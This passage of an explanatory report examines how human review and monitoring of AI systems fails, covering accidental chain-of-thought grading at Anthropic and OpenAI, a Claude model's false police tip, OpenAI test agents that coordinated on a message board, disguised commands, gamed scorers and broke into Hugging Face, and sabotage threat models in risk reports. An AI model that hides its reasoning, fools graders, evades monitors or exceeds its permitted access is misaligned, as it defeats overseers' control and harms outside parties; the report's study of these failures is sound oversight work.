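All of these arrangements assume the person has time to review the work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of the change in the work's value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

These are probably overestimates. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated the effect of AI on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

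But suppose the answers are roughly right, and people use the time they save to produce more. A team that used to write 20 changes a week, each needing an hour of review, now writes 60. If its reviewers still have 20 hours, they can spend 20 minutes on each change or leave two thirds of the changes unread. The gap between speed and value also suggests that some of the extra work wasn't very important. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build a dashboard that would not otherwise have been worth the time. Skipping such work is the easiest way to reduce the reviewers' load.

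The survey also asked people how they review AI's work, and whether AI had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence. METR did not have the capacity to analyse those answers, which would be better evidence of the state of review than the productivity figures are.

The volume of AI-written code has also grown in public software. In February 2026, METR (2026) cited an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 4% of all commits, or saved changes, on GitHub. The patches in METR's experiment with maintainers were unusually easy to review, since the human-written versions changed only about 17 lines on average. A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need three or four minutes to read 17 lines, and about 33 hours to read 10,000 lines that an agent wrote overnight.

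Asking people to approve only the key decisions, as Zhu and colleagues did, greatly reduces reviewers' work but doesn't remove the limit on how much they can check. Each run took 20 to 25 minutes. Ten copies of the system working for eight hours could complete about 190 studies and would need 570 approvals, or one every 50 seconds. Approvals made that quickly would mean very little. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spent on each decision, so it is hard to say how far the system could be scaled up before people could no longer check its decisions properly.

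### Automation bias and loss of skill

Even reviewers who have enough time may trust an AI's suggestions too much. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

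Experience helped, but even the experts did far worse when the machine made a bad suggestion, and their errors were no longer independent of the machine's. The experiment involved no real patients, and the radiologists might have been more careful in a clinic, but also more tired.

Using AI for a long time could also weaken the skill that makes an expert worth consulting. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but doctors still did some procedures without it.

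The researchers compared those unassisted procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

The study cannot show that AI caused the decline, because it did not assign procedures to the two periods at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Doctors who used the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the earlier 28.4%. Either the AI did not fully make up for the lost skill or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, in which case the ability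 might return quickly.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on people who review AI models. Their skills could be at greater risk in one respect, because a doctor still performs the whole colonoscopy, while an engineer may stop writing code and only read what AI has written. New engineers might never learn to spot the faults that today's experts recognise because they have made them. A developer could check for a decline by testing its reviewers on planted faults every few months, without AI help.

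## Errors in training and testing that went unnoticed at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reviewers, however skilled and attentive, can't find errors in records that nobody reads. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally broken one of their own training rules, which concerns the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. At Anthropic, the same error affected three models.

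### Why developers don't grade the reasoning

Suppose a model in training has to repair a program and is scored by automated tests. It writes in its reasoning that the problem is too hard and that it will change the tests so they always pass, and then does so. Anyone who reads the reasoning can see the cheating, even if the final code looks ordinary. In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-4o was much better at detecting this kind of cheating in a more advanced model when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

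Suppose the grader can also read the model's reasoning and takes off points for any plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Both earn the same score, so training may teach either one. If the model learns to hide its plans, the developer can no longer spot the cheating by reading the reasoning. Developers therefore try to score only the model's actions and answers.

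A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence in any case. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any leading model to describe its own reasoning completely and accurately. It made the weaker claim that a model would struggle to plan something complicated without leaving traces in its written reasoning, because it needs that reasoning for long chains of steps.

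### The fault at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to a small group of customers. It discloses that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes, each of which is one scored attempt at a task. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

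In the February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. This turned out to be untrue for some of that model's training. In the April report, the company wrote that it does not "generally" train models this way.

Similar faults had occurred before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a commentary by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, cites an earlier disclosure in Opus 4.6's system card that a separate error had exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also lists Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid grading it. Redwood argues that the smaller fault in Opus 4.6 should have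 prompted Anthropic to rework its process to prevent anything similar from happening again.

Anthropic does not know how much the larger fault changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they reasoned at length, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. The fault might have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable generally. One of Redwood's writers guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause. Claude sometimes thinks in its answers, which training does grade, and the habits it learns there may carry over to its reasoning.

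Before training, Anthropic examined its environments (the practice tasks and their scoring rules) and fixed numerous problems. During training, software monitored the episodes, and staff regularly spot-checked training data by hand. In Anthropic's tests on known ways of cheating, a key part of the software caught about 90% of them. One it did not reliably catch was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

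But these checks mostly covered what the model did and whether the tasks rewarded the wrong behaviour. A transcript can look completely normal even when the grader has read the model's reasoning. The fault is visible only in the exact text the grader received, which is probably why so many checks missed it.

Redwood estimates that a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most such faults before training. It suggests reading 100 random samples of what the grader saw. It also guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

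Redwood, an outsider, calls its own estimate wild speculation, and faults always look easier to find in hindsight. Still, even if the estimate is ten times too low, noticing the fault would have taken one person about a week.

Redwood also concedes that protecting readable reasoning was not a top priority, because Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relied little on it, and Redwood does not treat these faults as typical of the company's safety work. That is mostly fair, but Anthropic did rely on readable reasoning somewhat. When it considered whether Mythos Preview might copy itself to an outside server, it argued that the model would probably have to make such a plan obvious in its reasoning, though it counted the monitoring based on this as only a weak safeguard.

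Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk in a model of this ability, but that they showed a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### The fault at OpenAI

In the same commentary, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood had based its praise on how openly OpenAI's models wrote about misbehaving and on what it had heard about the company's efforts. Redwood could not tell from either which text a particular grader received. Its reviewers had the right expertise, but they worked outside OpenAI and had not seen the relevant material.

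OpenAI built software that detects when a grader can see a model's reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had accidentally been given this access during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

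OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure had done any damage. It found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. It also tracked a "monitorability score", which measures how useful a model's reasoning is for detecting misbehaviour. This score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

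OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft of this analysis before publishing it. Redwood's reviewer struggled to judge the main claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions and changed the text to address the main criticisms. Redwood then mostly agreed with the analysis. The reviewer wrote that, in their personal judgement, the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused.

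The remaining worry is that training may have suppressed rare statements. In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model mentions a harmful wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those. Since 1.5% of all episodes were affected, that is 15 episodes in a million. The average scores would barely move and the monitorability score could stay the same, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish. The developer would then lose its best evidence that something was wrong. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought such suppression unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood put the chance that it had happened at perhaps 3%.

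A rate of fifteen in a million may still mean many episodes, because these training runs are very large. OpenAI keeps their size secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't work out how strong the effect might have been. Redwood added that the published evidence would not convince anyone who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

Redwood's criticism improved what the public could read, but it came after OpenAI had released the models. Redwood offered to do more such reviews and pointed to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as an example.

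If such a fault is found late, it can also affect later models, because both companies train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. If a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, its successors may learn to do the same, and correcting the grader will not undo that. Redwood thinks that this effect on later models and the spillover from graded answers could easily matter more than the accidental grading did.

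### How much a spot check can find

A person's chance of finding these faults by reading samples depended mainly on how common the faults were. If a share *p* of episodes has a fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen episodes include at least one with the fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic's larger fault affected 8% of episodes, so the chance for 100 samples is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For a fault in 0.01% of episodes, the chance for 100 samples is about 1%.

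The reader may also fail to recognise a fault when looking straight at it. If that happens half the time, at random, the effective share is *p*/2:

| Share of episodes with the fault | Samples read | Chance of finding it if the reader recognises every case | Chance if the reader recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 99.98% | 98.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 95.0% | 77.7% |

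At two minutes per sample, reading 100 samples takes a little over three hours, which fits Redwood's estimate. Reading 30,000 samples would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, for a single training run.

Missing half the cases at random barely reduces a reader's chance of finding the common fault, because it appears in about eight of the 100 samples. A reader who doesn't know the rule is a much bigger problem. Someone who thinks graders are supposed to see the reasoning will pass all 100 samples, and would pass 30,000. If there is a 50% chance that nobody told the reader the rule, the chance of finding even the 8% fault drops to about 50%. Redwood likewise says that its proposed audit would have worked only if Anthropic had clearly explained what to look for.

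Choosing samples well can save a lot of reading. A wrong setting probably affects every episode from the same environment, so one sample from each environment could be enough to reveal it. Redwood also suggests looking more closely at the end of training, where the smaller fault was concentrated. If all of that fault fell in the last 1% of episodes, it would affect 1% of the episodes there, and reading about 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding it. But a company can only do this if it already suspects the right place.

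A few reviewers with clear instructions are therefore enough to find a fault that affects at least 1% of episodes. If a fault affects one episode in a thousand, they need to read about 3,000 samples, which takes about 100 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A company might do that occasionally but probably not for every model. Software has to search for much rarer faults unless someone knows where to look.

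Redwood describes a test that could detect this fault. Software takes random episodes, changes only the reasoning, and checks whether the score changes. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader must have access to the reasoning. Software can repeat the test many thousands of times, but a person has to think of it first.

Automated checks also miss errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists corrections that the company made after it improved its program for detecting cheating on benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the new version found three cases that the old one had missed. The model's score fell only from 53.1% to 53.0%, but readers of the original figure could not have known that it was slightly too high.

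Anthropic used both a model and staff to look for environments that might teach a model to seek power. An early version of Mythos Preview scored the environments from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18. Staff then reviewed all those above 5, plus the 0.3% that the model had failed to score, and found nothing concerning. They would not have seen an environment that the model wrongly scored at 5 or below.

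### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. During an automated test, it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The model wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

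The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police have not explained why the website did this, and they learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them. According to the police's dates in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and notified the department nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

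Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be writing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The company described the real-world impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. In this case, the impact was minimal because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

A review before the test might have prevented the tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A colleague who spent a few minutes reading the instructions beforehand, knowing that the model would visit random live websites, could well have asked about forms. Finding the tip afterwards was far harder. If it was the only one of its kind among 10,000 transcripts, a person who read 100 of them would have had a 1% chance of seeing it.

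Better instructions would not have been enough, and a technical block is safer. In another evaluation, Anthropic asked the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

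It is less clear who, if anyone, was reading the records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of transcripts from cybersecurity tests. The company began this review on 23 July, five days after the false tip. According to ITmedia's Japanese report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the company later extended the review to tests on live websites and to its staff's use of Claude. Starting with the tests most likely to cause serious harm was reasonable, but it left the tip unread for another two months.

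Anthropic used software for most of the search. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The program could search only the files it received, and according to SecurityWeek, the scan missed a separate batch. Anthropic found that batch in August while compiling material for METR, an outside group investigating the incidents, and identified a fourth case in it.

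The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows how large the search became. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read that many.

News reports on the false tip say when it was discovered but not whether a person or a program spotted it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the cybersecurity tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July and who, "if anyone", was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office complained that Anthropic had not addressed the first question in its earlier reply.

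Anthropic has also built a program that monitors tests as they run. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to minutes, but the program checks for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. Haiku 4.5 had internet access by design and only filled in a form, so the program might not have alerted anyone.

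## The Hugging Face incident: warnings that staff saw and did not pass on

Monitoring software that alerts a person prevents harm only if that person understands the alert and tells someone who can act on it. OpenAI's software raised alerts in the summer of 2026, and some of the company's staff knew what had caused them.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability communicated with each other without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents' activity came from an unreleased research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended.

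### What staff knew, and when

OpenAI gave its account of the events in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no action |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
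| 5 July | An internal server had gone down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders investigated, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

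The message board was on the server that supplied the agents with software packages, which failed in July. Agents had been leaving notes for each other there since 12 May, while OpenAI was training new research models. OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, which probably made agents more likely to think of using a message board during the July tests. If engineers had heard about the board in late May, they might still have had time to change the training.

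The problem grew on the evening of 26 June, when the agents took administrator control of the server. They kept it for more than a week.

When staff repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, they removed the credentials that the agents had shared and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. The repairs did not change the model's behavior, and by the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

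Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. Anyone who knew that OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet without permission would have had reason to ask whether those agents were behind the attack. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found credentials that the agents had taken and Hugging Face recognised them as ones it had already replaced.

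### Where the chain broke

The team in late May had the relevant material and probably recognised that something was wrong, since OpenAI describes the internet access as disallowed. The warning did not get from that team to the leaders who handled the July outage. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the team kept quiet or filed a report that nobody in authority read. If staff kept quiet, they need a clear duty to report and confidence that reporting won't hurt them, but if a report went unread, someone needs to be given the job of reading such reports.

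The first failure on 27 June seems to have been that staff did not recognise how serious the problem was. The responders knew that the agents had built a message board and were using the server to reach other parts of the network. The advice to carry on suggests that on-call staff thought finding the cause of the alert had settled the matter. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage still did not understand what those responders had found.

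The kind of test helps explain the advice. OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks and switched off some safeguards to see how capable the agents were, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Escapes from sandboxes, the isolated computer environments used for running tests, were also familiar. "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them", an anonymous employee told TIME, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The Decoder also cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

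But the message board was not part of the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and a score an agent gets with help from others does not measure what it can do by itself. The results were no longer reliable, which gave the on-call staff a good reason to stop the run even if they saw no danger in it.

Security responders may also have been the wrong people to judge this alone. They look for the hole an intruder used and close it, and in July they closed several. A researcher who studies why models pursue goals their developers did not intend would have been more likely to ask why the agents kept looking for each other, and whether they would do it again on a repaired server. OpenAI similarly notes in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Adding more security specialists to the response would not have helped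 much if they all overlooked the same questions.

The people deciding on the GPT-4o launch heard the testers' doubts and overruled them, but the leaders who handled the July outage received no such warning. They had the authority to keep the tests closed, and they acted quickly on the faults they knew about.

### "Should have" and "could have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day has almost the same sentence, but with "should have", which admits that people or procedures fell short, not only that an earlier response was possible. In the blog post, OpenAI also names weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings as a contributing cause of the incident.

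News reports quoted one version or the other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* quote "could have". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes "should have".

The one-word difference might come from a cautious lawyer or hurried drafting, so it may not mean much. Still, the stronger version fits the facts better. Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", but staff needed hindsight only to know how much damage would follow. The team in May could already see that agents were on the internet against the rules, and the responders in June could already see the board.

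OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the agents' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. No such monitoring covered these tests. The claim is plausible, but it may make the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. The company actually had a longer warning than that, since the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and responders had traced it to the right test.

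### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also published on 26 August, sets out their terms and findings. It states that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

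They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This material was far more useful than a summary would have been.

They established a good deal about the agents:

- About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
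- The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.
- Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the others.
- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had managed to disguise some of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale.

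The last finding matters to anyone who reviews transcripts because it means the transcripts may be wrong. It also seems to conflict with OpenAI's technical report, in which the company states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have meant that agents never altered a log after the event, whereas the investigators counted commands that were misleading from the start. The investigators could not address the discrepancy because they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

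Three people reading for ten hours a day over six days would have had about eight minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. The reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, and described these agents as often unreliable. They also warned that their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where the text said so. Such a statement is a useful safeguard because readers cannot see what was removed.

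OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is quite critical of OpenAI's models. But even unpaid investigators have a reason to stay on good terms with developers if they need an invitation to investigate.

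The investigation's biggest limitation was its scope. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at that week. Both periods exclude the late-May sighting. The 27 June alert fell within the official dates, but the investigation examined what the agents did and why, not why on-call staff let the test continue. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the accuracy of its report.

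As a result, the public knows about the employees' part only from OpenAI itself or from staff who spoke to reporters. OpenAI (2026) says that the security company CrowdStrike helped it validate what the agents had done, and that its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. Neither replaces an independent account of the decisions. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

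Filling this gap would have taken much less work than analysing 1,300 transcripts. An investigator would have needed the messages that staff exchanged on 27 June, whatever the late-May team wrote down, and perhaps a dozen interviews. The more likely obstacle is embarrassment or legal risk, which may well make a company more willing to show outsiders its models' reasoning than its managers' reasoning.

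### New rules for passing warnings on

OpenAI's technical report includes a plan to reorganise how the company responds to incidents. OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended, to its existing incident plan. The protocol has four parts:

1. A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. The examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.
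2. A route for warnings, whether they come from software or from an employee.
3. A clearer statement of which teams must take part in a response, including safety as well as security staff.
4. A decision on who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

These changes match the failures quite closely. The first part would have made the sightings in May and June reasons to escalate, whatever the people who saw them thought of the danger. The third would have put someone in the room on 5 July who might have asked about the agents' behaviour. The fourth would have required a named person to approve the restart on 7 July, although approval does little good if that person doesn't know about the board.

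On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since also made pausing the default response to the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. These alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

This will cause more false rejections, meaning needless pauses. Suppose that one in 50 of the alerts that staff can't resolve in half an hour is a real escape. Pausing every time is then worthwhile if an escape is more than 49 times as bad as a needless pause. If each pause lasts four hours, 49 of them add up to about eight days of lost testing. The Hugging Face incident disrupted OpenAI's work far more than that. OpenAI shut down an entire family of research models, and on 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

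The rule has a weakness because "false positive" can mean either that an alert was wrong or that the behaviour it detected was expected. The alert of 27 June was accurate, since agents were scanning the network. But a responder who considers hacking normal in a hacking test could dismiss such an alert in five minutes and believe they had followed the rule. The list of behaviours that staff must escalate is therefore at least as important as the time limit, and OpenAI was still developing the list in August.

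The protocol also does not say what employees should do if they disagree with the on-call staff's advice. If a responder on 27 June had wanted to stop the test, the obvious next step would have been to go to someone more senior, which takes some courage without a rule encouraging it. OpenAI later added release reviews and safety cases, but those deal more with whether a model is safe enough for the next stage than with how to respond to an alert in the middle of the night.

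### Pressure to ship

Some warnings did reach OpenAI's executives. In the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that two employees emailed executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The reporters saw the messages. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and put no further security measures in place.

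The headline's word "ignored" is slightly wrong, because the executives replied to the warning. They decided that the schedule mattered more, so this failure came at the last step of the chain, as with GPT-4o. The employees also seem to have been right about the particular weakness. OpenAI now says that monitoring would have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and that the monitoring was not running on these tests.

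OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the reporters that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Even if these channels work, an executive who receives a warning may be no more willing to delay a release. An employee who hears that the schedule comes first may also see less point in reporting the next odd thing an agent does. That might help explain the silence after late May, but nothing published shows that the late-May team knew about the emails.

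David Robinson made a broader criticism when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its framework for handling severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained why he left in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he objects to the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He wants protections more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

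Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him proposing two changes. He says that AI companies should draw more on the safety expertise of other fields, and that before they build much more capable systems, researchers need to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also cites a more recent incident, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. If so, clearer rules about who may stop a test will not be enough, because that person also needs a working switch.

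Robinson knew OpenAI's safety work well, but a claim about culture is hard to test, and the published summaries of his essay do not suggest that he took part in the decisions of May to July. Iterative deployment also doesn't quite describe what went wrong, because the agents escaped during internal testing and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. It is more plausible that the same habit had spread to testing, because staff found a hole, patched it and resumed the tests two days later, before anyone had worked out why the agents were using it.

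OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. After the incident, OpenAI did halt reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and safety work, at considerable cost. But by then its agents had already broken into another company, so this does not rebut Robinson's complaint that OpenAI waits for a failure before it takes enough care.

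## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before METR investigated OpenAI's agents, it reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models posed little danger. METR published three of these reviews between October 2025 and May 2026.

### What a risk report argues

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, consisting largely of test results. A risk report is the company's argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are, given their abilities, their behaviour and the safeguards around them.

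Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first risk report, a pilot covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for future obligations. It dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that help cause a later catastrophe. The report considered nine routes to such a catastrophe. For example, a model might hide back doors in code, poison the training data of its successors, or copy itself to an outside server. For each route, Anthropic weighed whether the model could do it, whether it was likely to try, and whether somebody would notice. If each route adds little risk and the list is reasonably complete, the total risk is low.

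The argument depends on the list being complete. METR accepted it, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the similar list of eight routes in a later report. If a company prepares for the eight dangers it has named, its success against them is little evidence that it could handle a ninth.

The routes can also depend on the same evidence. METR pointed out in its second review that Anthropic's case on three routes relied on one set of tests for harmful goals in the model. If those tests were wrong, all three arguments would weaken.

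### How METR worked

Anthropic gave METR the full text of its two sabotage reports, including passages it had removed from the public versions. METR sent written questions and discussed them with Anthropic staff on Slack. It also read a critique of each report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's critique of the pilot report, which Anthropic published alongside METR's.

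Reading the internal critique helps METR see where Anthropic's own experts have doubts. It also makes the two reviews less independent, since METR may focus on issues the staff have already examined. METR could reduce this problem by writing down its own objections before reading the critique.

METR also reviewed the removed passages, asking whether the stated reason for each cut was accurate, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harm to the public, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR thought all five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report were reasonable on balance, though Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. This review helps readers because they can't judge the cuts themselves.

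METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning likely to change the report's main conclusion. It raised no critical objections in the three reviews.

### The pilot: a wrong answer about training

METR received the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October. According to the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

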